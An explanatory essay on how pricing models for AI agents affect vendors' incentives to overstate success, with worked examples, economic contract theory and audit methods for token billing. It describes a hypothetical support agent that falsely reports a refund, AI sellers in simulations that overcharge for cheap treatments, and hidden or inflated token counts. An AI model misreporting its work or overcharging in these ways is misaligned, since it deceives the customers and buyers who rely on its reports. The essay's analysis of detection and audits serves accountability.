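# How pricing models for AI agents affect the incentive to overstate success

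## How are AI agents priced, and who can overstate their success?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. While a chatbot might explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can look up the order, refund the money, update the customer's record and tell the customer it has done so. Companies already use agents for a good deal of office work. Microsoft's agents submit expense reports and open IT help-desk tickets, and can handle financial planning or messages to suppliers, according to *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*, the price page for Microsoft's workplace assistant.

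The firms that sell AI agents (vendors) mostly charge for the amount of text the underlying model processes, for each employee with access, or for each completed result. The pricing method determines who bears the cost when an agent fails and affects what the vendor can gain when a failure is mistaken for a success.

Buyers have trouble telling the two apart because they usually see the agent's closing message and little of the work behind it. A log of the steps normally exists, but it can be very long. *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from the AI developer Anthropic, advertises a model for engineering jobs that run for days and involve more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that handle parts of the job under a lead agent. Nobody is going to read a log of that size in full. Inspecting the finished product doesn't always help either. A buyer can confirm that a refund reached a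 bank account, but properly checking a long market analysis means redoing much of it.

Agents also fail often enough for the checking to matter. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), from the investment firm ICONIQ, surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Almost half of the companies said that their agents need a person to step in on at least 30% of tasks, and the most common failure was a multi-step job that broke partway through. Such a job is easy to mistake for a finished one because much of the expected output is there. The companies find quality problems mainly through user feedback (67%), which misses failures that users don't notice, and monitoring (63%). Only 21% run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the product fail.

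### The pricing models

Under per-token pricing, the buyer pays for the units of text that a model reads and writes, whatever the result. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, works out the charge by applying a separate rate to each kind of token and adding up:

charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

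Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input, which is text the system has stored from earlier use. An agent that reads two million uncached tokens and writes 100,000 during a job therefore costs the buyer $20 ($16 for input and $4 for output), whether or not the job succeeds. Retries add to the bill. One company told ICONIQ that it had budgeted ten cents a run for a workflow, but the cost passed $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected themselves.

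Per-seat pricing, the older model in software, charges a fixed fee per user for a set period, regardless of how much the software is used or what results it produces. Microsoft's Copilot Business add-on, for example, starts at $21 per user per month on an annual subscription, with a first-year promotional price of $18 for customers who sign up by 31 December 2026.

Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays only when a system records an event that the contract defines as a success. This billable event is distinct from the result the buyer wants, and the gap between them causes most of the trouble with this pricing model. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its customer-support agent, Fin, resolves and nothing for the others, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. Vendors' definitions of "resolved" vary considerably. The vendor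 bears the cost of failed attempts and may not recover it at first. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom set its price while expecting each resolution to cost $1.21. Brad Maltz, a procurement consultant writing in Wharton Magazine, considers the model notoriously hard to run because outcomes must be "discrete, verifiable, and indisputable". He expects disputes where the two sides have not agreed on how to define success and how to attribute it to the AI.

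Many vendors combine pricing models. Microsoft's seat fee covers chat and several ready-made agents, but the company bills by use for "work you hand off" to more autonomous products such as Copilot Cowork. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent resolved the issue. Customers disliked the expense and could not forecast it, so Salesforce introduced a charge of about ten cents per action. TNW points out that customers still pay for actions that fail.

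A 2026 brief on AI pricing from the consultancy Bain distinguishes between charging for effort, such as tokens or credits, for an output, such as a sales lead that the AI recommends or a record that it updates, and for an outcome, such as a lead that proves to be qualified. Bain's test is who carries the quality risk. A vendor that charges per output gets paid even if the output is useless to the buyer. The phrase "outcome-based" tends to blur this distinction, and a price per output can look like payment for results even though the fee doesn't depend on quality.

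### How common each model is

Outcome-based pricing is still uncommon. Bain studied AI-native companies and older software firms adding an AI charge to their seat fees, and found that about 10% rely on outcome-based meters, compared with 55% for output and 35% for effort. About one in five of the AI-native companies still relies mostly on per-seat licences. Even where vendors advertise usage pricing, about four in five of those introducing AI pricing sell a fixed block of capacity in advance with no refund for unused capacity, which is economically close to charging per seat.

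ICONIQ's figures are higher. The table compares its latest survey with the previous one, published in its *2026 State of AI* (2026). The latest subscription share and the earlier average in the bottom row come from a summary by the trade blog SaaStr (2026).

| | December 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription or platform fee | 58% | 57% |
| Consumption-based | 35% | 42% |
| Outcome-based | 18% | 23% |
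| Pricing models per company, on average | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The two sets of numbers differ partly because of how they count companies. ICONIQ's shares add up to more than 100% because a company can use several pricing models, so its 23% includes companies for which outcome fees are secondary. Bain counts only the main basis on which each company charges. The word "outcome" may also cover different things. In ICONIQ's December survey, companies trying outcome-based pricing most often tied it to cost savings (36%) or revenue generated (18%). Cost savings are much easier to dispute than a closed support ticket, because someone has to estimate what the customer would otherwise have spent.

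The rise from 18% to 23% is plausible in direction but uncertain in size. With about 300 respondents in each round, five points is roughly one and a half times the standard error of the difference, even if both groups are treated as random samples. They were not random, since ICONIQ is an investor and its respondents include some of the companies it has invested in.

Bain thinks outcome-based pricing has settled only in customer support, because both sides can observe a resolved conversation, attribute it to the agent and write it into a contract. Fin and its competitor Sierra charge this way, and a third vendor, Decagon, also offers a price per output. Elsewhere, Bain sees individual companies taking a chance on it. Riskified, for example, takes a percentage of the online orders it approves and guarantees them against chargebacks, which are payments that a cardholder's bank reverses. Marketing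 results are open to dispute, and software engineering productivity is hard to measure consistently, so Bain expects outcome-based pricing to stay fairly narrow for several years. In a May survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by TNW, more buyers preferred consumption-based pricing (43%) than outcome-based pricing (27%).

That could change, because OpenAI has in recent months let some major customers choose to pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support interactions, according to *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, The Information's summary of its own story of 30 August 2026. The story cites a single person with direct knowledge, as *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes. OpenAI had made no announcement, and TNW described the customers, prices and terms as unknown. The terms would include what counts as a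 completed task and who decides, which matter most for the incentive to overstate success.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has since partly confirmed the report, though without supplying the missing details. In *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*, Hu (2026) reported for Reuters that Friar told an investor conference in early September that the company was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes. *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted in July that corporate IT teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months. Taylor also co-founded Sierra, which already sells agents on those terms.

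### Who can overstate success, and where

An AI agent can overstate its success in its message to the user, and the vendor can overstate it in the count on an invoice or dashboard, or in sales claims. An invented support conversation shows how each of these can happen.

An online shop charges a woman twice for one pair of boots. She writes to the shop's support agent, which the shop rents from a vendor for a dollar per resolved conversation. In such a contract, the shop is the buyer and she is the end customer. The agent tries to refund the second charge, but the payment system returns an error. The agent tells her anyway that the refund will arrive within five days. After a set time without a reply from her, the vendor's software marks the conversation as resolved and adds a dollar to the shop's bill. A week after the chat, the refund hasn't arrived, so she phones the shop and an employee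 issues it by hand. Some months later, the vendor counts the conversation towards a figure in its brochure, which promises an agent that "resolves 70% of enquiries".

The agent's message was false, since it said the refund was made but the log shows an error. This is an overclaim, which means that an agent says it did work that its records show it did not do. The vendor's count is harder to fault. If the contract lets the vendor count a customer's silence as success (an assumed resolution), the vendor billed correctly, even though the shop paid for a refund that its customer did not get. The brochure is the most misleading, because most readers will take "resolves" to mean that the customers' problems went away.

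The agent's message, the vendor's count of resolutions and its advertising can each be wrong while the other two are right. If the agent had admitted that the refund had failed and told the customer to ring the shop, she would probably still have stopped replying, and the vendor would have earned its dollar even though the agent was honest. If she had checked her bank account and written back to complain, the message would still have been false, but the count could have been right. A vendor with truthful agents and accurate invoices can still advertise its best client's resolution rate as typical.

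Only outcome-based pricing bases the vendor's pay directly on the number of successes. Under per-token or per-seat pricing, an inflated success rate can raise revenue only later, by persuading the buyer to renew. The vendor may also supply the evidence the buyer uses to make that decision. Microsoft's Copilot plans, for instance, come with analytics that measure "adoption, usage, and business impact".

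The refund message is a false report, meaning a statement that the records contradict. Metric gaming raises a measured number without a matching gain in what the number is meant to measure, and it can happen without any false statements. Suppose the vendor redesigns the chat window so that customers struggle to find the link to a human employee. More customers give up and stop replying, so the resolution rate rises, and every conversation counted as resolved still meets the contract's terms. Anyone who compares the agent's messages with its logs will find the false refund message, but to detect the problem with the hard-to-find link, the shop would need data from outside the count, such as how many customers telephone within the week.

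A misstatement can also be an honest error. The agent may have misread the payment system's reply, or a bug may make the vendor's software count a conversation twice. The term overclaim covers every mismatch between a statement and the record, whatever its cause, because intention is hard to establish with a language model. A vendor that knows its count includes abandoned conversations and tells buyers otherwise is doing something more serious. But pricing can matter even when nobody means to deceive. If a vendor charges per outcome, a bug that undercounts successes loses it money, so its engineers have good reason to look for the bug, while one that overcounts them raises revenue and may well go unfixed until a buyer complains.

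Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard. It arises when the party who pays cannot see the other party's effort or choices. The other party can then do less than it promised or report more than it did, so the payer has to base the contract on what both sides can observe.

A shop that uses an AI agent cannot see how the vendor built and tuned it, and a vendor with a great many conversations to handle cannot watch what the agent does in each one. The vendor receives the payment, not the model, so the price can affect what the model reports only through how the vendor trains, instructs or selects it.

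## When does a payment rule make overstating success profitable?

A vendor gains from overstating success when it earns more from a failure that the buyer mistakes for a success than from one it admits. The price determines the size of that gain. The vendor has to weigh the gain against the chance that the buyer finds out and what the vendor would then lose.

### One month of support conversations

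Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 10,000 support conversations in a month. The agent solves the customer's problem in 5,000 of them. In another 3,000 it fails and the customer asks for a human employee, and in the remaining 2,000 it fails and the customer leaves without replying. The vendor charges $1 per success, and the contract counts silence as success. The bill is therefore $7,000, including $2,000 for failures, so the shop pays $1.40 for each problem solved.

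The vendor could raise its revenue by $500 in either of two ways. It could teach the agent to solve 500 of the 3,000 problems that go to a human, or it could hide the link to the human so that 500 of those customers give up. The vendor gains most from whichever is cheaper, and hiding a link costs very little. The shop would struggle to notice the difference, because either way its reported resolution rate rises from 70% to 75% and its staff receive 500 fewer conversations. Only improving the agent raises the true rate, from 50% to 55%.

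Customers who left without saying anything are worse off, because the vendor already collects a dollar for each of them. Solving their problems would add to its costs and bring in no more revenue.

The shop could instead have bought the same service by the token, at an average of 40 cents a conversation, or by the seat, at $200 for each of 20 employees. Either would have cost $4,000 for the month. The table shows how four changes would affect the vendor's revenue that month.

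| Change | Problems solved | $1 per success | Per token | Per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves 500 problems that used to go to a human | +500 | +$500 | Rises if the solutions take more text | No change |
| 500 customers give up on reaching a human | No change | +$500 | Falls if the conversations get shorter | No change |
| The agent solves 500 of the silent failures | +500 | No change | Rises if the solutions take more text | No change |
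| The vendor relabels 500 requests for a human as solved | No change | +$500 | No change | No change |

Per-token pricing and flat fees can both distort a vendor's incentives without anyone reporting a failure as a success. Under per-token pricing, the vendor charges more if the agent says a job needs another attempt than if it says the job is finished. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, expect token fees to reward needlessly long answers. Under a flat fee, the vendor can raise its profit by spending less on each answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, warn that subscriptions can encourage providers to settle for lower quality for this reason.

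A vendor that charges per seat can still benefit from an inflated success rate when the contract comes up for renewal. If reporting a rate of 70% instead of 50% makes the shop ten percentage points more likely to renew a $48,000 annual contract, the inflation is worth $4,800 in expected revenue. Under the outcome fee, the vendor collects $24,000 a year from silent failures. The inflated rate would have to raise the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points to be worth as much.

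### Noise is a smaller problem than gaming

Economists first worked out the theory for a simpler case, in which the buyer can see the result of a job but not the effort behind it. (They call the hired party "the agent", whether a person or a firm. In the shop's case, the agent is the vendor, not the AI system.) Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, assumed that the result depends on both effort and luck. Paying by results then encourages effort, but it also exposes the hired party to bad luck, and someone who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The best available contract therefore balances encouraging effort against limiting the hired party's risk. In one of Holmstrom's numerical examples, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine keeps running, and a contract based on running time alone gets half the effort that the owner could get by observing the repairman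 directly.

Holmstrom then asked when a further signal would improve the contract. Write *x* for the result, *y* for the extra signal and *a* for the hidden effort. The signal has no value if the joint probability density splits as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

because *x* then already contains everything that can be learned about effort. In all other cases the signal is worth using, however noisy it is, provided it costs nothing to collect. For the shop, this is a good argument for counting how many customers telephone within a week of a "resolved" conversation, even though some of them will be calling about something else. It also supports excusing the vendor for failures on days when the shop's own payment system was down.

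The shop's main difficulty is that the vendor, unlike the hired party in Holmstrom's model, can improve its results without working harder. It can raise its count by hiding a link, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. Luck is a smaller problem. Over 10,000 independent conversations with a true success rate of 50%, chance typically moves the measured rate by only about half a percentage point.

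Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, came closer to the shop's situation by letting the hired party divide its effort between tasks. When the payer can measure only one of two tasks, the best rate of pay for it is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the payer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C is the hired party's cost of effort, and its subscripts mark second derivatives. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further the more the hired party dislikes risk (r) and the noisier the measure is (σ²).

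The shop can measure how many conversations its vendor closes, but not whether the vendor solved the problems of people who went quiet. If closing conversations takes enough effort away from solving those problems, the best rate of pay for closing them is zero or even negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for home renovation. If a builder's care is essential but impossible to measure, a fixed sum is better than any bonus for what the owner can measure, such as finishing on time. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

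This is probably the best theoretical argument for a flat fee, but it assumes people will do some good work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify that assumption by noting that workers may enjoy their jobs up to a point. The assumption is harder to defend for a software vendor, whose computing bill grows with every attempt and whose main reason to make the attempt is to get the customer to renew.

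Research on electronics companies found that they were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Bain's finding that outcome fees for AI have become established only in customer support fits the same pattern, though companies there can easily count closed conversations but not solved problems.

A measure can also distort work when every success it records is real. In George Baker's 1992 model, the worker knows the circumstances of each case, but the payer sees only an imperfect measure of value. The worker therefore puts effort where it raises the measure most. At a dollar per resolution, the shop's vendor would rather perfect 500 password resets than work on 500 payment disputes, even if the shop loses a customer over every dispute that goes wrong.

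In principle, a buyer could avoid these problems by passing all the gains and losses from the work to the vendor, but this requires being able to measure them. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a hired party that is indifferent to risk, because a suitable division of the proceeds already gives it the right incentives. Under such an arrangement, the shop's vendor would pay a fixed sum to run customer support, then keep any gains and bear any losses that resulted. But nobody can measure how much future business the shop loses when it annoys a customer. Holmstrom and Milgrom, following Baker, point out that the solution fails when the payer's true benefit is hard to observe, even if neither party minds risk.

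### When the vendor knows more than the buyer

The shop often learns what happened in a conversation only from the vendor. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts between someone who knows the outcome and someone who can learn it only through a costly audit. For example, a firm that borrows money knows its own profits. Without an audit, the repayment cannot depend on those profits, because the firm would always report the figure that let it pay least. The best contract with a fixed audit rule therefore resembles an ordinary loan. The firm repays a set amount and bears the cost of an audit only when it says it cannot pay.

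An AI vendor on an outcome fee gains from reporting good results, unlike a borrower, who gains from reporting bad ones. A shop that pays such a fee should therefore audit claims of success but need not audit admissions of failure. If it reviews only the conversations that end in a complaint, it will miss the failures it pays for when customers don't complain.

Some services are hard to judge even after the buyer has used them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses credence goods, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A motorist can tell whether the car runs after a repair, but not whether it needed a new engine. If the motorist pays only when the car works, the garage has no reason to leave it broken, but it still has a reason to make a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one.

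An outcome fee similarly discourages the vendor from leaving a problem unsolved, provided the buyer can see that the problem remains, but it leaves room to exaggerate how difficult the job was. A vendor could profit from exaggerating if it charged $1 for a simple resolution and $3 for a complex one. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested AI sellers in simulated markets where they had to solve the buyer's problem but could choose what to charge for. The sellers always overcharged when they could, except when they were instructed to care about fairness.

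Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can remove the problem if the buyer can verify which treatment the seller provided. Sellers then do best by setting prices that earn them the same profit on each treatment. If a simple treatment costs the seller 20 cents and a complex one 80 cents, charging 50 cents and $1.10 earns 30 cents either way, so the seller gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. The result also requires that buyers have similar needs and stay with the seller after the diagnosis.

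The buyer of an AI agent's services may know less than the motorist. The person waiting for a refund knows that it hasn't arrived, but the shop may never hear about it. A company that buys a market analysis may act on a wrong conclusion for years without tracing its losses back to the report.

### How much checking deters a false claim

Suppose the shop rewrites its contract so that a customer's silence no longer counts as success and the vendor may bill only for problems the agent solved. The vendor can honestly bill for 5,000 conversations, or it can add the 2,000 failures where the customer said nothing and hope nobody checks.

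Let *m* be the price of a success, *q* the chance that the buyer detects a false claim and *F* the penalty the vendor pays on top of a refund. Admitting a failure earns nothing. A false claim earns *m* if it goes undetected and costs *F* if the buyer catches it, so on average it brings in

(1 − q)m − qF

which is positive when

q < m / (m + F)

With a price of $1 and a penalty of $9, overstating success is profitable if the shop detects fewer than 10% of false claims. At a detection rate of 5%, each false claim earns the vendor 50 cents on average, so billing for all 2,000 silent failures earns an expected $1,000. At a rate of 15%, it loses an expected $1,000.

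If the contract provides only for a refund, *F* is zero and the audit rate needed to deter overstatement rises to the threshold of 100%. A vendor caught overstating success earns nothing, which is what it would have earned by admitting the failure.

If the auditor misses some false claims, the chance of detection is lower than the share of bills the shop audits. A reviewer who recognises half of the false claims has to check 20% of the bills to reach a 10% chance of detection. The same would apply if a language model audited the bills.

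Less checking is enough when the vendor could have done the job properly at a profit. If a real solution costs *c*, it earns the vendor m − c, while a false claim earns m − q(m + F) on average. The vendor therefore prefers the real solution once *q* exceeds c/(m + F). If *c* is 60 cents, this threshold is 6% with the $9 penalty and 60% with a refund alone. Cheaper and more capable models therefore reduce the vendor's incentive to fake work that the models can do, but not its incentive to hide a failure it can't fix.

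Checking costs money too. If an employee earning $30 an hour needs five minutes to review a conversation, each review costs $2.50. Reviewing 10% of 7,000 bills would cost $1,750, almost as much as the $2,000 at stake. With a penalty of $99, the threshold falls to 1%, and the 70 reviews would cost $175. Townsend found that random audits can be better than a fixed rule, and that they can be very rare if punishments are severe enough. But a vendor may refuse to risk $99 on a $1 sale, especially if an honest mistake could trigger the penalty.

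Townsend's contract also fixes the audit rate in advance. That rate is hard to maintain, because a shop that deters false claims keeps paying for audits that find nothing and may be tempted to stop.

The threshold applies only to claims that break the contract. Under the original terms, the shop would have been owed nothing even if it had audited every conversation.

### When reputation can replace audits

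A vendor that loses a buyer's trust also loses future business. Zhang and colleagues count this lost income as a cost of a bad reputation, and it belongs in *F* with the contractual penalty. Suppose the vendor expects $24,000 in further profit from the shop, and one exposed false claim makes the shop one percentage point more likely to leave. The expected loss is $240, and adding it to the $9 penalty lowers the detection threshold from 10% to 0.4%.

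The calculation changes for a vendor that routinely overstates success, because the shop can leave only once. Billing for all the silent failures brings in $2,000 a month, against a possible loss of $24,000. Leaving aside refunds and penalties, another month of this is profitable if the chance that the shop finds out and leaves is below about 8%. But routine overstatement is easy to find if anyone checks. When 2,000 of 7,000 bills are false, a random sample of ten has about a 97% chance of containing at least one false bill.

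Reputation can replace audits only where buyers would learn the truth without one. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts credence goods with experience goods such as wine, whose quality becomes clear once someone has bought or consumed them. A flight booked by an agent is closer to an experience good, because the buyer will discover a wrong booking without an auditor. Even then, the vendor's future business has to be worth more than what it could gain by overstating success before the buyer notices.

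A known end date can undo the effect of reputation. Erlei and Meub (2026) explain why in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using a market that lasts 16 rounds. In the last round, a selfish seller has no reputation left to protect, so buyers expect it to cheat. Good behaviour in round 15 therefore earns the seller nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A vendor that is about to withdraw a product or expects to go bankrupt is in a similar position.

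Erlei and Meub also ran such markets with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, playing four sellers and four buyers. Without rules against it, sellers with no stated goal almost always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. They cheated slightly less when buyers could recognise them from earlier rounds. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff barely changed, and the buyers facing them earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise sellers, compared with $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. The buyers looked mainly at the price and kept coming back. Each buyer knew only its own history, so a public record might have worked better. A role-playing game is also weak evidence about how commercial agents behave, but a company that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers shouldn't assume that the agent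 will punish dishonest ones.

The prospect of future business can restrain the buyer as well. If the shop decides what counts as solved, it can save a dollar each time it denies a real success. But Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that a firm has less incentive to break its promises about pay when the continuing relationship is worth more to it.

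### If the vendor isn't a calculating cheat

The audit threshold assumes a vendor that weighs gains and losses equally and chooses each false claim deliberately. A vendor that dislikes risk would stop making false claims at a lower detection rate. One with little money may not stop even at a higher rate, because it can't pay a penalty larger than its assets.

The assumption of deliberate choice is more doubtful. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, who study how to design contracts for AI services, defend treating an AI agent as if it maximised its payment minus its costs. They argue that providers seek profit and that agents may absorb that goal through design or training. Their evidence is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse at complex engineering tasks, which its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed to letting the model decide how long to think and to setting its default effort to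 medium. This shows a provider saving computation, but it doesn't show a model misreporting its results to earn its provider more money.

A model may make false claims for reasons unrelated to price, and a contract penalty cannot deter it from doing so. The threshold still affects the vendor's incentive to fix the problem once it finds out. Suppose the vendor discovers that a software fault causes all 2,000 false claims. With the $9 penalty and a 5% chance of detection, repairing the fault would cost the vendor $1,000 a month in expected income. With a 15% chance of detection, the repair would save it an expected $1,000 a month.

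## What do per-token and per-seat prices reward?

A vendor that charges by the token is paid even when a job fails, so its direct incentive is to overstate how much work it did, rather than how well the work succeeded. A vendor that charges by the seat gains by doing less work than the buyer expects. Under both prices, false claims of success can be profitable only indirectly, by keeping a customer or hiding that the vendor saved money by doing less work.

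### Counting more tokens than the model wrote

Buyers usually have to accept the token count reported by the provider, the firm that runs the model. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can inflate this count even when the buyer sees every word of the output, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much.

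The provider's profit on an answer is

profit = r(reported tokens) − c(generated tokens) − c(misreporting)

where r is the charge and c stands for computing costs. The cost of generating the answer doesn't depend on what the provider reports, and the buyer receives the same text either way, so an extra token on the bill is almost pure profit. Competition can strengthen the temptation. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens and earn as much per answer, while its apparently lower price attracts customers.

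This would be harder for a provider that had to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, because a model would almost never produce some of the odder splits. Finding the longest count that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method always works, but the researchers found a profitable shortcut. On a small model from Meta's Llama family, the shortcut inflated the token count by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from almost its full range of likely tokens, and by 0.28% under the tightest of three settings. The researchers had also set the model to produce unusually varied text, as someone might for creative writing. An agent that issues refunds would probably run on settings that leave less room for this kind of cheating.

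Charging by the character removes the gain from misreporting how text is split into tokens, since "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this is the only pricing rule that gives the provider no reason to misreport the split, provided that the price adds up token by token and every character costs the same. A provider can convert its prices by multiplying the price per token by the average number of tokens per character, so $40 per million output tokens at four characters per token becomes $10 per million characters. Its average margin would stay the same, but some answers would lose money, especially in languages that need more tokens for the same amount of text. In tests with the Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable. Pay-per-character doesn't discourage padding, because a longer answer still costs more.

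The same group also designed an audit for providers that continue to charge by the token. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez describe an auditor who sends prompts to the provider and uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally need for each reply. The reported count minus this estimate is the evidence *E* from that reply. The auditor starts with a score *M* of 1 and updates it after each reply:

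new M = old M × (1 + λE)

Here λ sets how heavily each reply counts. An honest provider's differences average zero, so its score doesn't tend to rise, while a dishonest provider's score does. The auditor flags the provider once the score passes 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of a false accusation below 5%. In experiments, the audit caught misreporting providers after fewer than about 70 replies. The audit requires access to the model's token probabilities. An auditor can calculate these for a model that anyone can download, but the owner of a proprietary model would have to grant access.

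Both papers used freely available models, and the researchers played the dishonest provider themselves. The papers show that a provider could cheat, but they don't show that any company has.

### Reasoning that the buyer pays for but cannot see

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers typically hide most of this text, partly to stop competitors from copying their models, but still charge for it. In one request to OpenAI's o4-mini, reproduced in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025), 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were hidden reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) reports that four OpenAI models used between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token. At a ratio of 25 to one, a provider that overstated the hidden tokens by 10% would raise the output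 charge by 9.6%, and the buyer could not detect this by reading the answer.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit to verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens on a bill without revealing them. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and stores the fingerprints in a hash tree, a data structure that exposes later changes. An auditor samples the tree to check that it holds as many tokens as the provider billed. Because a provider could pad the tree with filler, a small model also scores whether the sampled reasoning is relevant to the text around it and to the answer. The audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged a tenth of the tokens.

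Wang and colleagues instead train a model to predict the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. The provider has to supply sample data in advance but plays no part in the audit. In one test, the predictions fell within a third of the true length about 64% of the time. An auditor could use such estimates to find a large or persistent overcharge, but not to dispute a single bill. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found weaknesses in both of these audits and in the one based on token probabilities.

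Agents give a dishonest vendor more ways to run up a bill. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun and colleagues point out that a vendor could split a job into needlessly small steps, or let its subagents exchange wordy messages or call tools that the job doesn't require. It could also instruct the model to think in as many steps as possible. The model would process all those tokens, so an accurate count would not expose the waste. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) presents an audit for such padding and tests it on commercial services, but doesn't claim that any of them pads its output.

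Nobody can say exactly how much reasoning a job needed, which is a problem for the buyer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that providers have an incentive to set the amount of reasoning strategically. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) connects such pricing to the theory of credence goods, such as car repairs.

### What resellers have billed for

The best evidence of unexplained charges comes from relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official services. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official services. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, an extra 60,000 tokens would cost 48 cents.

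The researchers could check account balances at six relays. All six charged exactly their listed price for the tokens they reported, including the unexplained surplus at one relay. A buyer who compared that relay's invoice with its price list would have found nothing wrong.

Wu and colleagues show that one reseller billed for tokens its customer did not send, but the cause of the surplus is unknown. The reseller may have added long instructions of its own to each request, in which case the model did process the extra text, or it may have altered the count. Wu and colleagues accuse no one of misconduct. None of these token studies shows a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic falsifying a count.

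### When a false success pays under per-token pricing

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that users have complained that a large share of their tokens goes to responses the AI never completes. The vendor can also charge for fixing a failure, as a contractor on a time-and-materials contract can bill for hours spent fixing its own mistakes.

On a single job, the vendor has little reason to hide a failure, because admitting it may lead to another paid attempt. But a buyer who keeps seeing an agent fail will eventually take the work elsewhere, which gives the vendor a reason to prefer failures the buyer doesn't see.

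Suppose an agent fails at a $20 job on which the vendor makes $8 in profit, and the vendor expects $400 in future profit from this buyer. If the agent admits the failure, the buyer has a 60% chance of paying for another attempt, which adds an expected $4.80 to the vendor's profit. The buyer also becomes two percentage points more likely to leave, which reduces the vendor's expected future profit by $8. Admitting the failure therefore costs the vendor $3.20 on average.

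If the agent says the job is done, the vendor loses nothing unless the buyer finds out. Suppose a buyer who does find out has a 50% chance of paying for the repair, worth $4 to the vendor, but becomes five percentage points more likely to leave, at a cost of $20. Each exposed false claim then costs the vendor $16. With *q* as the chance of exposure, the false claim is more profitable when

16q < 3.20

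or when the buyer discovers fewer than 20% of false claims. If the buyer did not hold an honest failure against the vendor, admitting one would earn $4.80 and a false claim could never be more profitable.

Under per-token pricing, the incentive to overstate success depends on how buyers react to reported failures. A buyer who cancels after every admitted failure gives the vendor more reason to hide failures, and then has to spend staff time and buy more tokens for any later correction. The incentive is weaker than under an outcome fee, where the buyer pays the vendor for the false claim itself.

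### Stopping early under a flat fee

Under per-seat pricing, every further attempt adds to the vendor's costs but brings in no extra revenue until renewal. The shop that pays $4,000 a month for 20 seats has 10,000 customer conversations in that time. Suppose 8,000 are easy and cost the vendor 10 cents each in computing, while 2,000 are hard and cost 60 cents each. The vendor spends $2,000 on computing and keeps the other $2,000. If its agent gives up on each hard conversation after 10 cents of computing, the vendor saves $1,000 a month and increases its profit by half.

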